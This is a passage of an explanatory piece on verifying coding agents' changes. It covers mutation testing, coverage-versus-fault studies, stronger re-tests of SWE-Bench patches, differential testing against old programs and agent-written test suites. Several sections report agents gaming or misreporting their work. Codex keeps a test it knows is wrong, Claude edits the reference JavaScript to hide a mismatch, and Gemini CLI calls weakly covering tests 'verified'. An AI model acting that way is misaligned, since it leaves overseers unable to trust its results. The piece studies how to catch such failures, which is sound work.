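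Petrović and colleagues compared files whose developers saw mutants with files whose developers saw only coverage. During review, the typical change gained one test edit in the mutant group and none in the coverage group. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more likely its tests were to kill new ones. The projects had chosen to take part, so their developers may already have cared more about testing. The researchers tested and rejected several other explanations, including the size of the changes and that developers were only trying to raise coverage.

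Meta uses mutants in a more automated way. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) introduced an approach that uses a language model to make mutants, then automatically generates tests to catch them.

Google's method was designed for changes written by people, but it would work equally well for changes written by agents. A 20-line change produces at most 20 mutants, and if the test suite takes ten minutes to run, 20 machines could test them all in ten minutes. A reviewer without time to read the whole change could start with the lines that no test runs and the lines where a mutant survived.

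This information comes too late for someone still deciding whether to delegate the job, because the change does not exist yet. For a refactor, a team can first mutate the code the agent will rewrite. Mutating `delivery_fee` would show beforehand that nobody had tested the boundary at 100, and one more test would fix that. For a new feature, the team can mutate the surrounding code beforehand, but it can mutate the new lines only after the agent writes them.

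### Whether the scores predict real faults

A high coverage or mutation score is useful only if suites with high scores also catch more real bugs. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether they do, largely over how to account for the number of tests in a suite.

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random subsets of 3 to 3,000 tests from the suites of their five programs. They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Bigger subsets usually did better on both, so the two measures tended to rise together. The correlation was weaker among subsets of the same size. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero, on a scale where 1 means that both measures rank the subsets in the same order. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office files, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

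"Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness" (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) concludes that low coverage can reveal poorly tested code but high coverage does not show that a suite is good, and it advises against using coverage as a target. However, the study judged the suites by how well they detected mutants, which are small faults deliberately added to the code, and not real bugs.

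Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of these bugs, 73% were coupled to mutants, which roughly means that tests good enough to kill those mutants would also expose the bug. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and mutants could not represent the remaining 17%. Suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for coverage.

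The same study contains some of the best evidence against relying on coverage alone. Just and colleagues compared 480 pairs of developers' test suites, one with the test that exposed a bug and one without it. In 258 pairs, adding that test did not raise coverage of the affected code, because the older tests had already run the same statements without failing.

In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues applied the fixed-size method to 231 real bugs and found that the correlation between killing mutants and detecting bugs almost disappeared. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues argue that the method itself produces this result in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Their co-authors included Holmes and Just, whose earlier studies had seemed to conflict.

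Chen and colleagues give the example of a bug in the Closure compiler that 23 of 6,068 available tests expose. If a researcher randomly picks a tenth of the tests, each of the 23 has a 90% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all of them is about 0.9 to the power of 23, or 9%, so about 91% of such subsets detect the bug. Detection therefore varies so little between subsets that, by their calculation, its correlation with mutation score could not exceed about 0.56, even if the score were as informative as possible. They also object to choosing a number of tests and sampling at random, because programmers write tests to try out a feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, and the number of tests follows from that.

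Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, revisited the question using more than 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods, each of which had once contained a real bug. When the models worked from the corrected code, those whose tests killed more mutants also caught more of the original bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Branch coverage, which measures how many outcomes of the program's conditions the tests try, correlated equally strongly with bugs caught. The number of tests made little difference. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, one for each model plus a second for each of the two models run in two modes. Among suites from any single model, the correlations were weak.

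The results were much worse when the models worked from code that still contained the bug. Coverage then gave almost no indication of whether the tests would expose it. One function was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it wrongly reported a difference if the program stored them differently. A model that saw this code wrote a test that expected the wrong answer, so the test ran the faulty line and passed.

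In the largest collection of real bugs, which comes from Google, Petrović and colleagues took 1,502 high-priority bugs and made mutants of the code before and after each fix. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%), they found a mutant that survived the old tests but not the test that came with the fix. Seeing that mutant when the bug was introduced would have pointed a developer to the missing test. Coverage would not have helped, because the old tests already ran that code. The researchers also examined 50 other bugs by hand and found no obvious mutation operator that could imitate 23 of them, for example because the mistake was in a configuration or a specification.

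The 70% is the share of bugs for which mutation testing would have given a useful hint. The share it would have prevented could be lower, because developers might have ignored the hint and most mutants are not closely related to any real bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and classes 9.92% of the mutants as strongly coupled to one.

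Together, these studies justify trusting bad results more than good ones. If the tests run little of a module or many mutants survive there, a team has good reason to read an agent's changes to it. A high mutation score is more reassuring than high coverage, but a difference of a few points between two modules means little, and neither figure estimates the detection rate.

### Testing agents' accepted changes again

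A more direct approach is to take changes that have already passed and run better tests on them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a description of a problem and has to change the code to solve it. The original tests combine the project's existing suite with the tests that developers added when they solved the problem. By the end of 2025, the 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 changes that passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

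One task involved Django, a framework for building websites. Its code had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the developers' own solution converts the password to text first. The original test ran the relevant line, but only with the password "secret", which is already text. As a result, 25 changes without the conversion passed, and failed only when a new test supplied a password of another type, such as a number.

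Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two stages. In the first, the language model GPT-5 read the problem, the developers' solution and their tests, and wrote additional tests with unusual inputs. It then revised any test that depended on incidental details of that solution, such as the exact wording of an error message. In the second stage, an analysis tool identified the lines in the same function or class that affected the changed code or depended on it. A coverage tool showed which of these lines the tests still missed, and GPT-5 wrote tests for them.

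The second stage used mutants written by a language model instead of generated by fixed rules. The model produced plausible-looking variations of the developers' solution that passed the original tests. Three models then voted on whether each variation was relevant to the problem and whether it behaved differently from the developers' solution. If a wrong variation passed the improved tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it. If a correct variation failed, GPT-5 relaxed the test that was too strict.

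The researchers measured each step's contribution by counting the tasks in which the new tests rejected at least one change that had previously passed. The first batch of additional tests did so in 190 tasks. Filling the gaps in coverage raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Asking a capable model for more tests therefore achieved most of the improvement, at least when the model could see a correct solution. After that, looking for wrong code that still passed was much more productive than looking for lines that had not run. The whole process cost about $5 for each task in which it exposed a wrong change.

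Harder tasks did not come with better tests. The best agent solved only 45.89% of SWE-Bench Pro, yet Yu and colleagues found wrong changes that passed the existing tests in 97 of 150 sampled tasks.

Stricter tests can also reject good work. Yu and colleagues checked the 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which the new tests required details of the developers' solution that a correct alternative might not share. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected changes. If they had left out the 53 tasks, the count would have been 1,683, or about 15%. They also examined 100 of the rejected changes and found that nearly half contained wrong logic, while about a third solved only part of the problem.

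Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, and the original tests rejected 3,959 of those 15,000 attempts. The stronger tests rejected another 2,184. If all the rejected attempts were wrong, the original tests caught roughly 64% of the known errors. The true rate may well be lower, because the stronger tests presumably missed some errors too.

A team that delegates similar work would usually start with weaker tests than these. The benchmark's original tests include ones that developers wrote for each problem after working out the solution, and a team with a new bug does not have those yet. The team also lacks the correct solution that Yu and colleagues' method needs to derive stronger tests.

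## Using the old program to check the new one

A team whose tests are too weak to check an agent's work may still have a program that works. If the job is to translate or restructure that program, the team can check the result by differential testing. The old program supplies the expected results, so nobody has to write them down.

Suppose an agent has rewritten the leap-year function as a single condition, and the project has no tests for it. Three lines of Python compare the two versions:

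```
for year in range(1, 10001):
    if old_is_leap_year(year) != new_is_leap_year(year):
        print(year)
```

If the agent forgot the rule for multiples of 400, the loop prints 25 years, starting with 400. The person who wrote the loop did not need to know that rule or think to try the year 2000. Most programs accept too many inputs to try them all, and their output is harder to compare than True or False, so the full procedure has more steps.

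### Choosing what to compare, and on which inputs

The team first chooses a boundary, the point at which it will compare the two programs. It could compare the values that functions return, the text a command prints, the replies a server sends or the contents of a database after a run. The boundary has to exist in both programs, so when a team moves from Python to Java, printed output and server replies are usually easier to compare than internal functions.

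Comparing the old and new programs at a boundary deep inside them makes faults easier to find, but it also forces the new program to copy the old one's structure. Kling (2026), in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, accepted that tradeoff. He used coding agents to port part of the JavaScript engine of Ladybird, a web browser, from C++ to Rust, and required the new code to produce byte-for-byte the same internal instructions as the old. The port came to about 25,000 lines, took two weeks and caused no regressions in more than 65,000 tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running and compared their output for every script. The Rust code even copies how the C++ code assigns temporary storage, and he plans to simplify it once the project retires the C++ version.

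Willison (2026) commented that having a trusted implementation to compare against makes work with agents "much more of a safe bet." Kling still decided what to port and in what order, and he steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

The next step is to collect inputs. Recorded traffic resembles the inputs the program will receive, including real customers' odd data, but it can miss seasonal cases, as a recording from one week in June would miss year-end accounts. A script can generate other inputs from rules about what a valid one looks like. Fuzzing tools produce huge numbers of random inputs, often favouring those that reach new parts of the code. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes a system that uses fuzzing while a language model translates C into Rust. The fuzzer runs both versions until it reaches a time limit or finds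 an input that gives different results, which the system sends back to the model.

A team can also choose inputs by hand. Mike Krieger of Anthropic had agents port a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. According to Anthropic's guide to code migrations, the agents ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and fixed the differences until all seven matched. A final check compared the output of every command. The agents also wrote a broader set of tests and ran it four nights in a row, which exposed small faults that the scenarios had not covered.

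Differential testing goes back to work on compilers in the 1990s. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes several years of using it at the computer maker DIGITAL. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a C compiler, so McKeeman's team built test generators at seven levels of quality, the highest of which produced complete programs that compile, run and print their results. Even simple inputs exposed bugs. For example, one compiler rejected a number with too many leading zeros.

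### From a difference to a fault

Both programs need the same starting data, clock and random numbers. Christopher Chedeau, who blogs as vjeux, used Claude to port a Pokémon battle simulator from JavaScript to about 100,000 lines of Rust. Battles involve chance, so he gave both versions the same seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. With the same teams and moves, every turn should then end in the same state in both versions.

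Before Chedeau had this check, the agent had produced thousands of lines that compiled and looked impressive, but it had replaced complicated functions with simplified ones. Once it could compare battles between the two programs, it fixed about one fault every 20 minutes for three weeks. Chedeau raised the number of battles from 100 to 2.4 million, and 80 of those still came out differently.

Some differences between the two programs' outputs are harmless. The programs may print the current time, list items in a different order or round the last digit differently. Testers usually normalize the outputs before comparing them, for example by replacing every date with the same text and sorting lists whose order does not matter. But each rule can also hide a fault. A comparison that sorts every list will not detect that the new program puts a customer's invoices in the wrong order.

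A random input that exposes a real difference between the two programs is often long, and most of it is irrelevant to the difference. Automatic reduction shortens the input by deleting or simplifying one piece at a time, rerunning both programs and keeping the edit if the difference remains. McKeeman's tool had 23 kinds of edit, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1. It typically cut test programs of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

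When the programs disagree, someone has to decide which one is wrong. At DIGITAL, most of the bugs were in the compilers used for comparison, not in DIGITAL's own. A tester with three or more programs can take a majority vote, but with only two, someone has to consult the specification or ask what users need. If the aim is to replace the old program without disturbing its users, the old answer usually stands even if it is odd, because people may depend on it.

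### Random programs for C compilers

Regehr, whose random tests exposed faults in the agents' C compiler, had earlier helped build Csmith, one of the best-known tools for this kind of testing. Csmith writes a random C program, compiles it with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares a number that summarizes the program's final state. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose result is undefined and 52 where a compiler may choose among several results. Csmith's programs must not depend on any of these, because correct compilers could then give different answers.

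Over three years, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Of these bugs, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another.

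GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding random programs to those suites barely raised their coverage, yet the random programs found bugs that the suites had missed. They ran mostly the same lines of compiler code, but with unusual combinations of language features.

### Narrowing down a fault with GCC

Carlini used GCC differently when his 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. A compiler translates the kernel's C files one at a time, and output from two compilers can be combined in one kernel, so he could replace part of the new compiler's output with GCC's, which he trusted.

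His script compiled a random minority of the files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files built with the new compiler. If it failed, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With 64 suspect files and a single bad one, halving the group each time would find it in six more builds.

Even after the new compiler could compile every file, some pairs of files failed together, although each file worked without the other. This could happen, for example, if a function in one file called a function in the other and together they overflowed a small memory area. Halving does not find such pairs. If files 2 and 7 out of eight fail only in combination, files 1 to 4 work and so do files 5 to 8.

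Carlini used delta debugging, which also tries removing smaller groups and keeps each removal if the failure remains. In this example, the kernel still fails when files 3 and 4 are switched back to GCC, so the search can ignore them. Switching files 1 and 2 back makes the kernel work, so at least one of them matters. Continuing the search leaves files 2 and 7.

A team replacing a large application could do the same if old and new modules can call each other. But the method only locates failures that a test has already revealed. Here the test was whether the kernel worked, and Regehr's random programs later revealed many mistranslations that this test had missed.

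### Characterization tests

If the old program will soon be unavailable, perhaps because its licence is about to expire, the team can record its outputs while it still runs. A characterization test records what existing code does now, whether or not that is correct.

In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates this on a short, confusing function that seems to strip formatting tags from text. He gives it the words "plain text" and deliberately writes a wrong expected result. The test fails, and the error message shows what the function returned, so he copies that into the test. When he tries a pair of empty angle brackets, the function returns nothing. That may be a bug, but he would usually keep the test either way. He once fixed what he took for a bug, and users who had relied on it complained.

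In *Empirical characterization testing* (2025), Mark Seemann, who blogs as ploeh, worries that someone who copies an answer into a test could accidentally write one that cannot fail. He sometimes writes the result he expects, sees the test pass, and then breaks the program on purpose to make sure the test fails, which is mutation testing by hand. For one test with three assertions, he broke the program in three different ways. That test also used a stand-in for the email system that recorded messages instead of sending them, so he could check an effect that the function's return value would not show.

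McKeeman suggested adding random tests to a suite whenever they raised coverage, with the program's current output as the expected result. He argued that a wrong recorded result does no harm, because a later difference only prompts the developers to look. This is less safe when an agent does the work, because it may treat a recorded bug as a requirement and undo a correct fix to make the test pass. It helps to label such tests clearly. Once the old program is gone, the team can't run it on new inputs, so it is worth recording its output for many more inputs than seem necessary.

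### Running both versions on live traffic

A team can also run the new code beside the old code while customers use the system. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) introduced a tool that does this for Ruby programs. For each request, the tool runs both versions in random order and returns the old version's result to the user. It records any difference between the results and how long each version took. If the new code crashes, the tool records the error without showing it to the user.

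GitHub's developers wanted more than tests because old databases contain faulty records, and users come to rely on how the program handles them. A team that does not know about those records is unlikely to write tests for them.

GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes how the company used the tool when it replaced the code behind its merge button. The old code was a script built on Git, the standard version-control program. The new code used libgit2, a separate implementation of many of Git's functions. GitHub began by running both on 1% of requests. Most mismatches occurred because the old code ran out of time, and the rest were differences in timestamps, because the new code was reading its own clock. The developers fixed this by passing both versions the same time.

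As they raised the percentage, more interesting cases appeared. In one, libgit2 reported a conflict where Git reported a successful merge, although Git's merged file was plainly broken. The file had 768 conflicts. Git's script returned the number of conflicts as an exit code, which holds only the remainder after division by 256. For 768 the remainder is 0, which means success. A bug in Git also caused a second mismatch, while a third occurred because libgit2 lacked a step in choosing which earlier version to merge from.

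After four days of fixes, both versions ran on every request for 24 hours without a mismatch. GitHub had compared tens of millions of merges in total. When it later replaced libgit2 for a related operation, GitHub (2023) first compared the old and new code on its test suite and on all open pull requests in its main project, then ran another live experiment.

This method is dangerous for code that changes anything outside itself. If both versions of a payment function run, the customer may pay twice. GitHub therefore advised using Scientist only for operations that read data. For other operations, a team can give the new version a copy of the database and stand-ins for outside services, then compare the resulting data and messages with the old version's. This may still miss faults that depend on the real services.

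### Agents translating C into Rust

Many researchers have used language models to translate C into Rust, a language designed to prevent the memory errors that cause many security flaws in C programs. Because the original C program is available for comparison, these projects show how well agents do under differential checks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, used two agents, neither of which could edit the original C program. One translated the program into Rust, starting with 15 tests. The other searched for inputs on which the two versions behaved differently, partly by writing a fuzzer suited to that program. In each of ten rounds, the second agent added three tests, and the translator then had to correct the Rust code.

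On six small programs with hidden, handwritten tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 89.2% of the tests after its first translation and 98.2% after the ten rounds. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 passed 94.7% without the extra rounds, so better checking made up for a weaker model. But the two-agent process used much more computing time and cost $201 for the six programs.

Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the second agent chose tests only to raise line coverage. They compared the methods on 57 programs by running each method's translations against the other method's tests. The translations made with the adversarial agent passed 95.1% of those tests, and those made with the coverage agent passed 58.4%. The gap exaggerates the difference in quality, because the adversarial tests were harder by design. All the programs were deterministic command-line tools, which are unusually easy to compare.

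*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined how well such checks work in practice. Of 34 translation systems, 11 had public releases with runnable versions of both the original C code and the system's Rust translations. All 11 releases contained faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs.

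The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. For example, one function should calculate n(2n − 1), which is 15 when n is 3, but the Rust version calculates n² and returns 9. The system, VERT, recorded this translation as passing two checks. In the released code, one check never reached the line that compared the results, and the other only replayed saved inputs, which almost none of the programs had.

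Other checks ran an input that exposed the fault but compared too little of the output. One checked only whether a test program reported success when it finished, and the program reported success even after printing that a test had failed. Comparing the full output worked much better. A system called FLOURINE had rejected every faulty file that Hassnain found in its collection, but its developers had released the rejected files by mistake.

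Several of these systems date from 2024, so the number of defects is weak evidence about current agents. But a team could easily make the same mistakes in its checks, and planting faults in the new program is a good way to find out whether it has. Hassnain tested the study's own comparisons this way. They caught 91% of the planted faults for one system but only 20% for another, where most of the missed faults were in code that the inputs never ran. Only one of the 34 systems came with a report that its check had been tested on translations known to be wrong.

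### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the old and new programs give different results on a share r of all inputs. The chance of seeing no difference in n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

```
(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r is about 3/n
```

If the old and new programs give the same output on 10,000 inputs, a team can be 95% confident that they differ on less than 0.03% of inputs. If the program handles a million calls a day, that still allows up to 300 differences a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the team would need three million inputs without a difference.

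Chedeau's remaining 80 differences in 2.4 million battles are a rate of 1 in 30,000. At that rate, a run of 10,000 battles would have a 72% chance of showing no differences. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for a sample as small as Krieger's seven scenarios. By the exact formula, even if those scenarios had been a random sample of what users do, seven matches would have been consistent with differences in up to 35% of cases.

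The calculation holds only if the test inputs are drawn the same way as the inputs the program will later receive. Syzygy, another system that Hassnain retested, translated a file compressor, and the translation reportedly passed a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. The formula would put the difference rate below 0.0003% for inputs of that kind. The translation still failed on an empty file, which was outside that range. Fuzzing has the same problem, because a clean run only shows that the difference rate is low on inputs like the fuzzer's, which may not resemble customers' data.

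Ten thousand requests from one customer may also amount to far fewer independent inputs. If the agent has used a set of inputs to fix its code, a clean result on that set no longer counts as evidence that the new program matches the old one, so the team needs to test with fresh inputs after the last fix.

### Old bugs, intended changes and shared errors

A new program that perfectly matches the old one still has its bugs. GitHub's comparison revealed old bugs in Git because different people had written libgit2 separately. If an agent had faithfully translated the old merge script, the translation would probably also have reported 768 conflicts as a success, and the comparison would have missed the bug.

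Deliberate improvements cause the opposite problem, because the comparison reports them as faults. In 12 of the defects Hassnain counted, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the original C. A team can tell its tool to ignore a known difference, as Scientist allows, but that may also hide an unintended one in the same place. It is usually simpler to have the agent translate the program exactly, compare the two versions, and then make the improvements separately.

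If there is no old program, a team might ask agents to write two versions and compare them, but this works only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) cites a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote separately from the same specification did not fail independently. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and they suspected that this was because the compilers worked so differently inside.

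*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested the same question with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Combining several versions by majority vote improved reliability on average, but most errors could be traced to weaknesses in the specification. Using a different model would not reliably remove such errors, because every version starts from the same specification. Two versions by the same agent may also share its misunderstandings, and comparing them would then show no difference.

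An agent can also remove a difference between the two programs by editing the old one. Chedeau put the original JavaScript in comments beside the Rust code for reference, and found that Claude sometimes changed the JavaScript to solve a problem. The agent should be able to run the old program but not edit it.

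## Having agents write the missing tests

A team with few tests and no old program to compare against can have an agent write the missing tests quickly. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the tests from 240 existing projects and asked agents to replace them. Codex took about two minutes per project on average. If such tests caught the mistakes that agents make, a lack of tests would no longer limit what a team can delegate. Whether they catch those mistakes depends largely on where the tests' expected answers come from.

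### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

One of the 240 projects was a geometry library that calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex noted the mistake while planning its tests. The correct area for a circle of radius 2 is 4π, but the test it kept expects 8π. Codex had been instructed to make all the tests pass without changing the code, so a correct test would have violated its instructions. In another project, Codex wrote a test that expected a clear error message when some inputs were missing. The program crashed during a subtraction instead. Codex had found a bug, but it changed the test to expect the crash.

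An agent that doesn't notice a mistake in the code can copy it into the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected wrong solutions that five small language models had written for short programming exercises, then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation that contained only the description of the exercise.

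Showing a model both the description and the code was barely better than showing it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not help. Suites written from the description probably did better than suites written from the code because their expected answers were better. Coverage cannot explain the advantage, since both kinds of suite ran at least 95% of the lines on average, and the suites written from the description often reached the fault less frequently.

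The percentages would not carry over to current agents, since the models were small and the study left out every exercise they had solved correctly. But the circle example shows that a much stronger model can still write a wrong answer even when it can tell the answer is wrong. If the code is in doubt, the expected answers have to come from another source, such as the specification or a rule that holds for every input. For example, decompressing a compressed file should give back the original.

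### Writing tests from a specification

An agent can't copy mistakes from code it has never seen. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents a detailed specification of a program, without the program or its code, and asked for a complete test suite. The benchmark covers 165 open-source command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The median application has about 7,000 lines, and the median specification about 5,600 words.

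To make the specifications clear, the researchers had an agent draft each one from a reference test suite, so that it described every behaviour those tests check. Other agents then built programs and test suites from the draft. When a program or test suite failed because the draft was ambiguous or wrong, an agent corrected the draft. The process stopped once problems in the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures in the generated tests.

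The applications also have an average of 74 mutants each. An agent made each mutant by changing the program to break one requirement and, as far as possible, nothing else. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test fails. The reference suite catches every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

The table gives the results for six models. A test is valid if it passes on the original program, and only valid tests count towards the mutants killed. In a separate exercise, the models built the programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the models' versions.

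| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs | Cost per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

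Claude Opus 5 followed the specifications well enough to build programs that mostly worked, and nearly all the expected answers in its tests were right. Its test suites still missed 44.5% of the mutants, mainly because they tested too few cases.

One application searches source code, and its specification requires the search command to accept several files. Opus 5 caught a mutant that ignored the second file because one of its tests supplied two, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests only ever supplied one. Another mutant produced an auto-completion script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test for that feature checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant survived.

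The weaker suites were also much smaller. Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer. Every model tended to do worse on longer specifications.

Egashira and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program while it wrote the tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Running the program gives the agent the correct output for any input it tries, but the agent still has to think of useful inputs, such as two files instead of one.

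More reasoning did help, but it cost more. GPT-5.6 Sol killed 31.3% of the mutants on its low reasoning setting, at $0.45 per application, and 46.5% on its extra-high setting, at $2.40. That is roughly six more percentage points for each doubling of the cost. Pooling the tests of several models added less. The suites by Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together killed 59% of all the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone.

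Most teams have nothing like these specifications. When the researchers replaced them with the developers' own documents for 30 extensively documented applications, the share of mutants GPT-5.6 Sol killed fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

The 55.5% is not an estimate of the detection rate. The mutants are deliberately narrow, and agents' real mistakes may be cruder and easier to catch. But an agent that misreads a requirement may repeat the mistake in both its program and its tests, and mutants made by a different agent would not reveal this.

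Newer models will probably do better. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 90 tasks in which an agent, this time with access to the code, must write missing tests for a described behaviour in a real project. The best models completed under 45% of the tasks when the benchmark came out, but Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 67% and Opus 5 has reached 62%. The most common failure was again a missing case, and the models that wrote the most tests did not score higher.

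### Writing tests for code that already exists

Pasternak and colleagues found much stronger results. They used 240 projects of at most 10,000 lines each, split equally between Python, C++ and Rust. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5, Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Cursor ran Grok 4.6. The researchers renamed parts of the code so that the agents could not simply recall the original tests. They created up to 120 mutants of each project, for example by flipping a comparison, and measured how many each test suite killed.

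| Lines in the project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Original human-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 81.7% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| All projects | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |

The agents' average lead over the human-written tests fell from 18 percentage points in the smallest projects to 8 in the largest, where Codex did slightly worse than the human-written tests. The agents also killed fewer mutants in C++ (69%) than in Python (84%). But the human-written tests were weakest in C++ too, so the agents still did better there.

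Claude Code gained part of that lead by writing more tests. It covered 2.2 lines of the program per test, while the human authors covered 8.5. When the researchers replaced the functions under test with ones that did nothing, 13.5% of Claude Code's tests still passed, as did 10.7% of the human-written ones.

Logs of 675 further Codex runs suggest where agents could improve. In 15% of the runs, Codex left relevant code unread or knowingly skipped behaviour it could have tested. In 56%, it never tried to measure coverage, so it confirmed that its tests passed without checking what they missed. Pasternak and colleagues gave it new instructions to list every source file first, take expected answers from an independent source and check coverage before stopping. On 41 projects, these instructions raised the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%.

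A program can also prompt the agent. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI reported that its tests for a class were "generated and verified" when they ran only 42% of the lines. The paper's supervisor program checks the coverage after each round and decides whether the agent should continue, analyse the difficult code more closely or stop. It raised line coverage by 32.3% with Gemini CLI and by 6.0% with Claude Code. These figures don't measure how many mutants the tests kill.

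Agents were less dependable at translating tests, which many migrations require. Pasternak and colleagues had already translated 50 C++ projects into Rust, and they asked agents to translate the tests too. The translated suites killed 49% to 51% of the mutants on average, compared with 56% for the originals. The translated suite was weaker than the original in 55% of the projects, and in the worst case the score fell by nearly 70%. New suites that the agents wrote from the Rust code nearly always scored at least as well. But a new suite may treat mistakes in the translated program as correct, whereas a faithfully translated test keeps the expected answer from the original program.

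### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol killed 37.7% of the mutants in *TestSuiteBench* and 72.4% in the study by Pasternak and colleagues, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and how each study measured success.

The most important difference is access to the source code. An agent that reads `amount >= 100` can see that it should test an order of exactly 100, while an agent with only a specification has to work out which cases a programmer might get wrong. Running the finished program does not reveal those cases, which fits the finding that access to the program hardly helped.

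An agent can also get the expected answers easily by reading the code, because Pasternak and colleagues treated the existing code as correct. The test that expects an area of 8π counts as a success by this measure, since it would catch most changes to the wrong formula.

The mutants also differed. Many tests will detect a flipped comparison in the middle of a program, but Egashira and colleagues selected faults that hardly any of several hundred reference tests would detect. Finally, the human-written tests in the 240 projects were fairly easy to outperform. The reference suites in *TestSuiteBench* catch every mutant because the researchers designed the mutants around them, and agents had helped write those suites.

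Agents are already good at writing characterization tests, which check that a program still does what it does now. A team needs these tests before a refactor, and agents can produce them with little effort. For a new feature, the agent has to base its tests on a specification because the code itself may be wrong. Even good models left many requirements untested when they worked from a specification.

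### Telling agents which technique to use

In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu tested whether naming a testing method in the prompt would lead an agent to write better tests. He asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust, using 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as fuzzing, mutation testing or a theorem prover. Luu also tried four longer sets of instructions. He ran every version 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

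No version clearly beat the rest, and giving no advice did better than average. Luu could not distinguish the results of adding "make no mistakes" from chance. He warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

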